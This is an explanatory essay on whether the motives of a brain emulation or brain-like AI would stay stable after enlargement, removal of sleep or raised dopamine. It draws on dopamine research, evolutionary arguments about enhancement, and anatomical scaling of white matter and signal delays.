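# Would humanlike motivation stay stable in a larger or altered brain-like mind?

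## What would have to stay stable in a brain-like mind

A brain-like design is an artificial mind whose learning and motivation work on the same principles as a brain's. Nobody has built one. Engineers might build one through whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Or they might work out the general principles by which brains learn and come to want things, and use them to build a new mind that doesn't have any particular person's memories.

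Either kind of mind would escape some limits that biology sets on people. A skull holds only so much brain, a body has to sleep, and glands and nerve cells keep the brain's chemistry within a narrow range, but none of these limits has to apply to software. The question is whether a humanlike mind would keep recognisably human motives, and whether those motives would stay consistent with one another, once somebody changed these limits.

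Suppose a nurse agrees to have her brain scanned, and the copy runs as software with her memories, her affection for her sister and her dislike of her landlord. Engineers then give the copy ten times as much cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. They also remove its need for sleep and raise its level of dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning. Does the copy still want what the nurse wanted, and if not, what went wrong?

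The case assumes a copy of the nurse's inner workings as well as her manner. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations by what causes their outputs. An emulation matches a brain's outputs because it runs the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation need only match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. Such a model is a poor guide to how changes inside the diarist's brain would affect her behavior, because it doesn't reproduce the brain's internal dynamics.

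### How a brain gets its motives

Infants lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces, as Robinson and Berridge (2024) note in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. But some desires, such as wanting a pension, are absent in infancy.

One way of dividing up the brain accounts for both facts. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives and reactions such as hunger, pain and fright. The learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, starts with very little knowledge and learns within a lifetime what the world is like and which actions serve the drives. For example, the steering subsystem responds to things like warmth, food and other people's company, but has no concept of a pension. Over the years the learning subsystem learns that money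 tends to bring those things, and by middle age the person wants a pension without thinking about the warmth it would provide.

The division is rough. Signals run in both directions, and it is debatable whether the machinery for a drive like curiosity is in the brainstem or in the organisation of the cortex itself. Still, the adult goals of the nurse's copy depend on both subsystems, so a change to either could alter them.

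Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, carry many of the signals between the two. They change how large groups of neurons respond and learn, and they also act on one another. The review *The Brainstem in Emotion* describes dopamine as inducing a "seeking" disposition towards the environment, and serotonin as working against several of dopamine's energising effects. An engineer who raises only dopamine therefore also shifts its balance with serotonin.

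The best-studied of these signals is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted before:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the value the animal predicted a moment ago, V′ is the value it now predicts for what comes next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Learning moves the old prediction by a fraction α of the error:

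new V = V + αδ

Suppose a monkey hears a tone, expects 4 drops of juice and gets 10. No more juice will follow, so V′ is 0 and the error is 10 + 0 − 4 = 6. If α is 0.2, the tone's value rises to 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2. On the next trial the error is 4.8, and over many trials the prediction approaches 10 and the error approaches 0.

Dopamine neurons fire in much this pattern. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, they fire a burst when a reward is better than predicted, stay at their resting rate when it is fully predicted, and drop below that rate when it is worse. The dips have a narrower range than the bursts because a firing rate cannot go below zero.

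The formula also shows that the way the engineers raise the copy's dopamine matters. If they double every error, including the dips, the copy learns faster, and in the juice example the prediction still settles at 10. If they instead add a constant 2 to every error, learning stops only when 10 + 2 − V = 0, so V settles at 12. The copy would also learn to assign a value of 2 to a tone followed by nothing. More experience would not correct these values, because the copy learns them from experience. This calculation assumes an idealised learner, and a real brain may have ways to compensate, but it shows one way a small chemical change could lastingly change what a mind values.

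Researchers dispute how well the formula describes dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the prediction-error hypothesis among the most influential ideas in neuroscience but grant that it is "not without controversy". One reason comes from the experiments in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, in which animals met a cue that was only sometimes followed by a reward. Their dopamine response to the cue emerged after about 25 trials without the reward, while the dip in dopamine at the missing reward took about 107. Under the standard model, the two should develop together, or the dip should come first. The results fit better with a rival model, in which the animal looks back from a reward to what came before it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the same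 model.

*Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) reviews theories that dopamine also signals how surprising an event is, regardless of whether it is good or bad, and helps the brain model regularities in its surroundings. If these theories are right, raising dopamine could disturb the copy's beliefs as well as its desires. The rival accounts differ on what the dopamine signal computes, but in all of them dopamine plays a part in learning.

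### What "more dopamine" could mean

Tonic dopamine is the slowly changing background level, and phasic dopamine is the brief bursts and dips on top of it. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* gives typical firing rates of 2 to 4 spikes a second in the tonic mode and more than 15 a second in a burst, which lasts about a tenth of a second.

Prediction errors appear mainly in the phasic dopamine signal. Researchers more often connect the tonic level with motivation. *Tamping Ramping* takes up one proposal, that the tonic level tracks the average rate of reward, or roughly how rewarding the surroundings currently are. Mice bred without the protein that clears dopamine away have a raised tonic level in the striatum and run about far more than normal mice.

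The split is less clean than this suggests. *Tonic firing mode of midbrain dopamine neurons continuously tracks reward values* reports 19 neurons whose steady, non-burst firing rose gradually as the value of a reward rose, so the background seems to carry information about value too. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* notes that no single theory has yet reconciled dopamine's role in learning with its role in motivation. "A raised dopamine level" could therefore mean a higher background, larger bursts or a constant bias in the error signal, and there is no good reason to expect these changes to produce the same mind.

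There is a second ambiguity, between wanting (the drive to pursue a thing) and liking (the pleasure it gives). The two can occur separately, though people tend to assume that they go together. Robinson and Berridge expected that blocking dopamine would dull rats' pleasure in sweetness, but rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum still made the usual facial expressions of enjoyment when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. In other rats, stimulating the dopamine system increased the pursuit of food without increasing the signs of pleasure. Facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure, but people with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, also give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

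So the nurse's copy, with its dopamine raised, might pursue things harder without enjoying them more. An engineer who checked only whether it seemed happy could miss the change.

### Four tests of stability

"Stable" is too loose a word to test. It helps to break it into four questions.

1. **Are the goals kept?** This applies across the change (does the copy still want what the nurse wanted?) and also afterwards (does it hold to its goals from one week to the next?). New means to an old end are no failure. With ten times the cortex, the copy ought to find better ways of helping her sister.
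2. **Is contact with reality kept?** The mind's beliefs should still answer to evidence. A copy that devotes itself to protecting the sister from an imaginary plot has kept its goal and lost this.
3. **Does the system act as one agent?** Everyone has mixed feelings. The failure in question is worse, as when one part of the mind arranges a visit and another part, with plans of its own, cancels it.
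4. **Would the earlier self endorse the change?** That is, would the person before the change, if she understood what was coming, approve of the values held after it?

A mind has psychological coherence if it holds to its goals, stays in touch with reality and acts as one agent. A copy could be coherent in this sense without keeping the original person's goals. Suppose the nurse's copy loses interest in the sister over its first month and takes up number theory. It works steadily, its proofs are correct, and it has no internal conflicts. A psychiatrist would find nothing to treat, but the nurse's goals have gone, and she would probably be appalled. She would approve of other changes, such as the loss of her craving for cigarettes if she had asked the engineers to remove it.

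Addiction shows that people can be strongly motivated to do something they don't endorse. Robinson and Berridge describe intense urges to take a drug that persist despite a sincere desire to quit, sometimes years after the person stopped and even when the person no longer expects to like the drug much. They also describe an experiment that suggests interviews may not be enough to settle the first test. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were sampling them equally, but they kept choosing the cocaine. A mind may be wrong about what it is pursuing, so a test of its goals has to look at what it does as well as what it reports.

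The fourth test is the hardest to apply. Ordinary growing up would fail a strict version of it, since plenty of ten-year-olds would be dismayed by the adults they become. A fair standard is therefore whether an altered mind drifts further or faster than people ordinarily do. The later self's approval counts for little, because the change may also have altered how it judges. With an emulation, the engineers could keep an unaltered copy and ask whether it approves of the altered one. For a mind built from general principles, which has no such original, the nearest substitute would be the same design before it was enlarged.

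### Six changes, and no mind to try them on

The nurse's copy went through three hypothetical alterations, but enlarging the cortex brings several changes with it. The brain's size changes, and so do its proportions, because the drives stay the same size while the learner they steer becomes far larger. The wiring changes too, since each neuron either makes many more connections or reaches a smaller share of the others. Speed becomes a choice, because software can run faster or slower than tissue. The loss of sleep and the shift in neuromodulation bring the total to six changes, any of which might upset the others. Some writers argue that evolved brains resist any redesign of this kind.

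Brain emulation is a long way from allowing the obvious experiment, which is to copy a brain and watch whether its motivation stays stable. The largest wiring map of a brain to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, is of a male fruit fly. It came out in September 2026, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts it at more than 166,000 neurons, including the nerve cord. In 2025, the human map that Zanichelli and colleagues could cite covered about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the more hopeful assessments, suggests that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, but that a human emulation is still likely to take decades.

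A wiring map alone is also not yet a working mind. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The video showed the fly walking, grooming and feeding. The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, published a rebuttal, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The foundation points out that the walking and grooming routines were already programmed into the body and the brain model only switched them on. With a body like that, it adds, even a random signal can produce what looks like fly behaviour. The model also didn't carry the memories of any individual fly. The objection matters for the four tests too, because good behaviour in a simple setting may be very weak evidence about the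 state of the mind behind it.

Larger projects leave out more. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which a team ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But a cortex alone has no steering subsystem, so on the account above it has no drives that could go wrong. Stanford's "digital twin" of the human brain, covered in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), is an AI model that its makers plan to train on some 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, and it will not copy anyone's wiring.

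Zanichelli and colleagues add that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, so most have no dopamine level to raise. For now the evidence has to come from animals and people whose brains already differ in some of these six ways, and from simulated networks much simpler than a brain.

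## Arguments from evolution about redesigning a working brain

Human brains have worked in billions of people over thousands of generations, and natural selection has removed many of the designs that failed. One could infer that the surviving design is sturdy enough to tolerate some alteration. Pessimists infer less, because selection removes only the faults that show up in the conditions people live in. Neurons have always died now and then, so brains cope with losing a few. But no ancestor had ten times the usual amount of cortex, so selection could not have removed designs that fail at that size.

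The next step in the pessimistic argument is that the brain's parts evolved together, so each is adapted to the others as they are. The striatum, for example, evolved alongside a cortex that sent it signals of a certain number and strength. If engineers enlarge the cortex, the striatum will have to work in conditions where no striatum has worked before, even if they leave the striatum itself unchanged.

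Pessimists think the safe range is narrow because small disturbances can make people lose touch with reality. Drugs, brain tumours and lack of sleep can all bring on psychosis. The suspected causes of schizophrenia include too much dopamine in some places and too little glutamate signalling in others, and the disturbance is subtle enough that researchers still argue about it. The relative sizes of brain regions may matter as well as chemistry. Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that changes these proportions, and children who have it often lack the usual fear of strangers. But these are all cases of failure, and most people who miss a night's sleep stay sane. The cases show that the safe range has limits, but not how close the average brain is to them.

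The risks from successive changes may also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the first of the six changes to the nurse's copy has a 90 per cent chance of leaving her mind intact, and that this chance falls by ten percentage points with each further change because the brain has less slack left. The chance that her mind survives all six intact is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. If every change had a 90 per cent chance, the figure would be 53 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the slack runs out.

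Some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear in an altered mind. A person might never notice a slow change in her values, since she would judge each small shift by values that had already changed. Growing up also changes people's goals, but it rarely removes their empathy, and an altered mind's goals could change much more.

The argument is against the idea that engineers can increase a mind's intelligence without changing the rest of it. It doesn't rule out redesign, since someone who understood the brain well enough could change one part and simultaneously adjust everything that depends on it.

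### Speeding up or enlarging everything at once

Some changes don't change how the parts of a brain relate to each other. If engineers speed up every part of the nurse's copy by the same factor, each part still receives signals from the others at the same rate relative to its own activity, so no part ends up in unfamiliar surroundings.

A little mathematics makes this exact. Let x be the state of the whole brain and u(t) the input from the senses at time t. The brain changes according to some rule f:

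dx/dt = f(x, u(t))

Now run the same brain k times faster, with input that also arrives k times faster. Its state y follows the rule

dy/dt = k f(y, u(kt))

and the solution is y(t) = x(kt). Random noise aside, the fast brain goes through the same states as the slow one in 1/k of the time. Even the delays along nerve fibres shrink in step, because they are part of the simulation. Evolution couldn't have produced such a brain, since nerve cells can't fire a thousand times faster than they do. The absence of very fast brains in nature is therefore no sign that speed is harmful.

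But the rest of the world doesn't speed up. The brain has no central clock and keeps time through the activity of its neurons. Suppose it links an event to a consequence only if they occur within ten seconds of each other (an invented figure). At a thousand times normal speed, that window covers a hundredth of a second of outside time. If the nurse's copy tells her sister a joke and the sister smiles half a second later, more than eight minutes have passed for the copy, and she may not learn that the joke worked.

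Engineers could put the copy in a simulated world that runs at her speed, or slow her down whenever she deals with ordinary people. Either would fix the timing, but if she spends most of her time in the fast world, she lives through nearly a thousand years for every year her sister lives. Although the equation guarantees that her brain works as it did before, a human attachment might not last for centuries, and nobody has lived long enough to test this.

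Multiplying the neurons in every region by the same factor is less certain to work. The proposal is to do this first, and only then to experiment with different relative sizes. The argument is again that evolution had little room to try it, given the disadvantages of a large head. But the wiring can't keep all its proportions. In a network with ten times as many neurons, each neuron would connect to only a tenth of its old share of the others unless it made ten times as many connections, which would raise the total number of connections a hundredfold.

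The defence of uniform enlargement doesn't cover the nurse's copy anyway, since the engineers enlarged only her cortex.

### The Algernon principle and its exceptions

There are obvious reasons why evolution didn't make brains faster or larger, but other possible improvements deserve more suspicion. According to the Algernon principle, if a simple change to the brain were an improvement, it would probably have evolved already. The principle is named after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, but the effect doesn't last. Mariven, in *What is Algernon's Law?*, traces the principle to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and quotes his version as "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". Others extend it to all biological enhancements, or treat it only as a rule of thumb.

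A drug might improve memory by raising acetylcholine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals. If more acetylcholine were simply better, why doesn't the brain already make more? Perhaps it would use too much energy, or perhaps people with sharper memories remember many things that aren't worth remembering.

*The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement* gives iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples. I don't think iodine is strong evidence here, because it mostly corrects a deficiency.

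 Coffee is a better example, since it does raise alertness above the ordinary level, though it does so partly at the expense of sleep.

A bigger limitation is that the principle concerns how many children hunter-gatherers raised, not whether their motives were stable. A change could have reduced the number of descendants someone left without affecting her goals, beliefs or mental unity. The hidden drawback that the principle predicts might therefore be a greater need for calories rather than a loss of sanity.

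Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, apply the principle by asking of any proposed enhancement why we have not already evolved to be that way. They describe three kinds of satisfactory answer.

Sometimes the trade-offs that shaped a trait have changed since it evolved. A craving for sugar and fat was useful when food was scarce, but it now makes people ill. An engineer can adjust such a trait to current conditions without being able to design a whole brain.

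In other cases people's values differ from what selection favours. Many people want contraception because it reduces the number of children they have. Selection also did not particularly tend to make people happy, so a higher baseline of happiness might be good for them even if it would have left them with fewer descendants.

Finally, evolution had no way to make some things, such as silicon chips. It can also get stuck with a design that every small change would make worse. A smaller appendix, for instance, seems more prone to infection, so selection may preserve an organ that people would be better off without. And evolution is slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it.

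An enhancement with none of these answers deserves suspicion. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, mention laboratory mice whose genetically improved memories came with greater sensitivity to pain. They also address Powell and Buchanan's objection that this reasoning assumes evolution produces optimal designs. They reply that overrating evolution only produces false alarms, so an enhancement that passes anyway is all the more promising. This is a fair defence of trusting enhancements that pass, but it also makes a failure weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

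### Size, sleep and dopamine

A larger brain is the easiest change to defend against evolutionary objections. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for about 60 per cent of metabolism. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. Because food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans, Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that moderately more brain growth could be beneficial. Neither limit applies to a brain-like mind that runs as software.

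But they have moderate growth in mind, and the nurse's copy has ten times the cortex. They also point out that a trait may have failed to evolve for more than one reason. The food a brain that large would need and the difficulty of childbirth are enough to explain why nobody has one. Because such brains never appeared, we can't tell from evolution whether their owners would have been sane. Passing the test removes one reason for pessimism about size but provides no evidence of stability.

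It's unclear whether removing the need for sleep would be safe. Sleep saves energy, which matters less to a well-fed person and not at all to a program. But Bostrom and Sandberg note that it has other functions, which scientists understand poorly, and they recommend caution about stimulants such as modafinil for that reason. If sleep serves only the body's metabolism, a copied brain may be able to do without it. If the need comes from the way neurons learn, the copy inherits it, because she runs on the same dynamics.

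Bostrom and Sandberg discuss an imaginary drug for compassion. They argue that the body could easily have evolved to make such a substance itself, so there must be some reason why it didn't. Although they don't discuss dopamine by name, the same argument applies to higher dopamine levels. Mice that lack a single protein have higher levels, so evolution could have raised them through a simple change.

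The remaining arguments for raising dopamine are changed trade-offs and differing values. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that amphetamine and methylphenidate, which both raise dopamine, help people concentrate but make them less broadly aware of their surroundings. That would have been a bad trade-off among predators, but it may suit an office worker, or a copy with no predators to fear. This supports a modest adjustment for a particular purpose. The argument from differing values, in this case the value we place on happiness, gives less support because dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking. Overall, the evolutionary case for raising dopamine is weaker than the case for either of the other two changes.

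### What brains are robust to

A more general reply to the pessimists is that living things aren't so delicate. Kitano (2007), in *Towards a theory of biological robustness*, calls robustness one of the fundamental characteristics of biological systems. Robustness often comes from feedback and redundancy. An autopilot uses feedback to hold its course when the wind changes, and it has spare sensors in case one fails. Brains have similar protections, and after an injury, surviving areas can sometimes take on new functions.

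Brains are robust to the problems animals meet, such as ageing, injury and unfamiliar hunting grounds, but an emulation allows changes of a different kind. Engineers could switch off one type of receptor in one region, or double the output of the virtual adrenal glands without changing anything else. No illness or accident has such a targeted effect, so evolution never selected for brains that could cope with one.

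Work on other biological networks supports the distinction. *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* describes networks in which many inputs pass through a small core and out to many targets. Multiple routes through the core make the network robust, but a large enough disturbance to the core can disrupt the whole network. The comparison with brains is loose because these are networks of genes, but neuromodulators have a somewhat similar position, since small groups of cells release chemicals that affect much of the brain. Dopamine may therefore be riskier to alter than a patch of visual cortex.

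A brain that resists accidental disturbances will also resist deliberate ones, which makes it harder for engineers to modify. If they raise its dopamine, for example, it may cancel out part of the increase. This resistance protects the copy's motives for as long as the mechanisms behind it still work.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the brain's capacity to adapt gets used up. Optimists imagine adding a little cortex, waiting a few years while the brain learns to use it, and then adding more. If each adjustment restores that capacity, the chances in the earlier calculation don't have to fall with every step. One mechanism that might restore it is homeostatic plasticity, the slow adjustments by which neurons keep their activity within a working range, but evolutionary arguments alone can't settle how much change such mechanisms can handle.

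### Life without a body

The economist Eli Dourado argues in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* that even an unaltered emulation of a human brain would "almost certainly go insane". He is responding to his former teacher Robin Hanson, who expects brain emulation to be the most likely route to advanced AI. Dourado says human minds evolved for life in the Palaeolithic and already suffer from the move to offices and processed food. He puts the rate of severe depression in developed countries at 15 per cent. He argues that moving from an office to a computer would be a far larger change. Engineers could simulate sunlight, exercise and a suitable diet, but they might miss thousands of other influences for every one they thought of.

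Even by Dourado's figure, 85 per cent of people living in an environment they didn't evolve for are not severely depressed. Moving to a computer may well be worse, but he has no evidence of how much worse, so "almost certainly" is too strong.

The missing influences Dourado lists may also be easier to reproduce than they sound. Sunlight and exercise affect the brain through its nerves and through what the blood carries to it, so engineers would only have to reproduce what arrives by those routes, not every feature of the outside world. This is still hard, because the signals respond to what the brain does. Fear, for example, speeds up the heart, and the brain then senses the faster heartbeat. An emulation would need a simulated body that reacts correctly, and a crude one might disturb the copy as much as a change to her brain would. Dourado's argument is a good reason to take the body seriously,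 but it doesn't show that the problem is insoluble.

### Testing on copies

Engineers can save a digital mind and restore it later, a large advantage that neither evolution nor doctors have had with biological brains. They could store the nurse's copy, raise the dopamine in a duplicate and watch what happens. If the duplicate became paranoid, they could return to the stored version and try a smaller increase.

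One way to use this freedom is to shape an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, which Bostrom calls "emulation modulation". A simulated drug could act on a single region and stop at once, whereas a real one spreads through the brain and takes hours to wear off. Sceptics doubt that any drug, real or simulated, could give a mind exactly the values its makers intend, and argue that anyone who knew how to design one would already have solved most of the problem of specifying values. This objection is weaker if the engineers only want to keep the nurse's motives as they were, because they can compare against her original brain. They would still need to know which of its features to preserve.

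Testing also has limits. Suppose engineers run a thousand altered copies for a simulated year each and none becomes psychotic. Even if the runs were independent, a true rate of 0.3 per cent a year would produce this result about one time in twenty. The runs aren't fully independent, because every copy has the same genes, memories and weaknesses, so testing a thousand copies of one person is in some ways closer to testing one patient than a thousand. A one-year trial also wouldn't reveal a fault that takes ten years to develop.

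Gradual drift needs a different check. Suppose fifty successive adjustments each weaken the copy's attachment to her sister by 2 per cent. No single step is noticeable, but after all fifty only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, of the attachment remains. Engineers could catch the loss by measuring the attachment in each version and comparing it with the stored original, but they would miss it if they compared each version only with the one before.

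A test detects only the faults it checks for, and repeated testing can make this problem worse. If engineers discard every version that fails, they will keep any whose faults the tests can't detect. An interview can easily miss a motive even when nobody is trying to hide it, as with the cocaine users whose choices contradicted their own reports.

If the copies are conscious, experimenting on them also raises a moral problem, because a failed experiment may leave a person in terror. Restoring a backup after an hour might only mean losing an hour's memories, but restoring it after ten years would erase a decade of someone's life.

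### When human psychology is a fair guide

The pessimists cite psychosis and the optimists cite recovery from brain injury, but both use evidence about humans to predict how a machine would behave. This is usually a mistake, because a machine can produce humanlike behaviour by unfamiliar means. David Jilk and his co-authors argue that it is appropriate, and even crucial, when a machine imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They suggest that the drives behind social life may be necessary for developing human abilities, and could also make such a machine friendlier to people.

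Jilk takes the idea further in a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*. He thinks a machine is more likely to share human interests if it is humanlike throughout and its makers raise it much like a child, in a caring environment. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes a broader case for basing expectations about the safety of general AI on animal and human intelligence, but notes that today's language models take a statistical rather than a biological approach.

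There are two reasons to doubt the hopeful part. Social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so a mind built from general principles might have a human's ability to learn without a human's concern for others. An emulation would copy those instincts, but they don't guarantee good behaviour even in humans. Ordinary people have taken part in slavery and genocide, and much of their decency depends on the society around them.

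The condition that Jilk and his co-authors set also becomes harder to meet as the alterations grow. An unaltered copy of the nurse performs the same computations as the nurse, so human psychology is a good guide to the copy. A copy with ten times the cortex may perform different computations, and nobody yet knows at what size human psychology stops being a good guide.

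## What anatomy shows about wiring and delay in larger brains

Mammal brains range from well under a gram in a shrew to about eight kilograms in a sperm whale, so anatomists can compare them to learn how wiring changes with brain size. Their findings bear mainly on whether a large mind can act as one agent, because distant parts of a brain can only work together if signals pass between them quickly enough.

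Allometry is the study of how the parts of a body or brain change in proportion as the whole grows. Many of its findings take the form of a power law:

y = a·x^b

In the equation y = ax^b, x and y are the sizes of two parts, a is a constant and b is the exponent. If x and y are both volumes, the two parts grow in proportion when b is 1, and y grows proportionally faster than x when b is more than 1. Multiplying x by 10 always multiplies y by 10^b, so the exponent alone is enough to extrapolate how much y grows.

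### Longer wires take up more room

The cortex consists of grey matter, which holds the bodies of neurons and their short connections. The white matter beneath it consists of long fibres (axons) that link distant regions. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex*, compared the volumes of the two in 59 species, including an elephant and four whales and dolphins. White matter volume grew as grey matter volume to the power 1.23, and species deviated from this relationship by only 18 per cent on average. They attribute the relationship to the longer fibres a larger brain needs to reach its distant regions.

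If the human cortex were ten times larger, white matter would fill roughly 61 per cent of the cerebrum (the brain without its cerebellum and brainstem), up from 48 per cent. This estimate uses scans of 58 women from *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021). The women's cerebrums averaged 905 cubic centimetres, of which about 430 were white matter. The other 470 or so were nearly all grey matter, which we treat here as all cortex. Ten times as much grey matter is 4,700 cubic centimetres. White matter scales as grey matter to the power of 1.23, so it grows by a factor of about 17, to 7,300 cubic centimetres. The enlarged cerebrum would fill 12 litres.

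Other studies give different estimates of the exponent. Ardesch and colleagues found 1.10 across primates, *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reports 1.18 for monkeys and apes, and Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, found 1.28 across 45 mammals. With these exponents, the white matter volume would be between 5,400 and 8,200 cubic centimetres.

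A single scaling law may not hold for all mammals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* reports that the relationship differs between groups of mammals, and *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* finds that rodents and primates scale differently. The exponents in the second paper imply that ten times as many cortical neurons would take up about 45 times the volume in a rodent but only about 9 times in a primate. The primate figures are the better guide to an enlarged human brain, but humans already have the largest primate brains, so there are no primate data for larger sizes.

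### Why a large brain can't connect everything

White matter would grow much faster still if every neuron connected directly to every other. Braitenberg (2001) notes that N neurons would need N² − N fibres, so ten neurons would need 90 and a hundred would need 9,900. The human cortex, with roughly 16 billion neurons, would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ fibres.

The volume grows even faster than the number of fibres, because the fibres also get longer. The average length is proportional to the width of the brain, which is proportional to the cube root of its volume V. If every fibre has the same thickness,

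V ∝ N² × V^(1/3), which gives V ∝ N³

Ten times as many neurons would therefore need a thousand times the volume. If each neuron instead sent just one fibre across the brain, volume would grow as the number of neurons to the power 3/2, and ten times as many neurons would need about 32 times the volume.

Real brains avoid this problem by leaving out most of the possible connections. *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling* (Changizi, 2001) estimates that the share of other neurons each neuron connects to falls as grey matter volume to the power −1/3. In a cortex with ten times the volume, that share would drop to 46 per cent of its original value. But the paper also estimates that the network's diameter, the most steps needed to get from any neuron to any other, stays at about two.

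Ardesch and colleagues studied connections between regions rather than single neurons. They divided each hemisphere of the cortex into 50 regions and counted how many pairs had a detectable link. In the Senegal galago, a small nocturnal primate, 52 per cent of pairs were linked, compared with between 31 and 37 per cent in the great apes, including humans. The links were also more local in humans than in chimpanzees. Connections shorter than a fifth of the brain's length made up 60 per cent of the total in humans and 41 per cent in chimpanzees.

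Even after the researchers adjusted for the smaller number of links, signals in large brains needed more steps to get from one region to another. More processing probably happens within local groups of regions. That saves space, but Ardesch and colleagues suggest that it may leave fewer alternative routes when something goes wrong, and so make human brains more vulnerable to strokes and developmental disorders. If so, the enlarged copy of the nurse would have fewer alternative routes in its brain than the nurse has in hers.

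### A narrower bridge between the hemispheres

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In *Differential expansion of neural projection systems in primate brain evolution*, Rilling and Insel (1999) scanned 43 individuals from 11 primate species to compare the size of the callosum with that of the rest of the forebrain. In larger brains, the connections between the hemispheres were relatively smaller, while those within each hemisphere were relatively larger. They concluded that the hemispheres become increasingly independent as brain size increases. The rear of the callosum was a partial exception because it made up a larger share of the callosum in larger brains, which may help them join the left and right halves of the visual scene.

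Ardesch and colleagues later found that the cross-sectional area of the callosum grew as the surface area of the cortex to the power 0.88. Each square centimetre of callosum served 90 square centimetres of cortex in the galago, 132 in chimpanzees and 211 in humans. If the surface of a human cortex grew tenfold and the callosum followed the trend, each square centimetre of callosum would serve about 278 square centimetres of cortex.

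*The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* divides the area of the callosum by the size of the whole brain in elephants, humans, carnivores, other primates and rodents, and the ratios differ elevenfold. This is less informative than comparing one area with another, as Ardesch and colleagues did, because an area divided by a volume falls as an object grows, even if its shape stays the same. A thousandfold increase in volume would by itself produce a tenfold drop.

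A relatively narrower callosum doesn't by itself divide a mind. Even after surgeons cut the callosum, patients mostly behave as one person in daily life. But a large brain with a relatively narrower callosum has to be more selective about which signals it sends between hemispheres.

### Slower conversations

Longer distances also delay signals. In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994) estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel between the temporal lobes of a human brain along an insulated fibre of average width. One such delay may do little harm, but a calculation that needs many exchanges would become very slow. The researchers proposed that brains avoid the delay by gathering the neurons for each fast, detailed task in one hemisphere, and that this is how the hemispheres came to specialise. Doty later estimated that a two-way exchange takes 50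 to 100 milliseconds or more.

Whether delay causes specialisation is debatable. Long connections also mature late, and the rapid growth of a child's brain may make them unreliable at first. That unreliability, rather than delay, could push tasks into one hemisphere. The delays are real under either explanation. *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains*, a talk by Wang (2004), gives a range of 10 to 200 milliseconds for a signal to cross a mammal's brain, compared with about 1 millisecond to pass from one neuron to the next.

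The 12-litre cerebrum would have about 13 times the original's volume of 905 cubic centimetres, so distances would be about 2.4 times as long (the cube root of 13). With unchanged fibres, the 25-millisecond crossing would take about 60 milliseconds.

Wider fibres can make up for some of this delay. In *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*, Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008) compared mammals from shrews to whales and found that white matter shifts from thin, uninsulated axons towards wide, insulated ones, which carry signals faster. But wider fibres take up more space. Speed in insulated axons rises roughly in proportion to width, so keeping the crossing time constant over 2.4 times the distance requires a fibre 2.4 times as wide, with almost 6 times the cross-section and about 14 times the volume.

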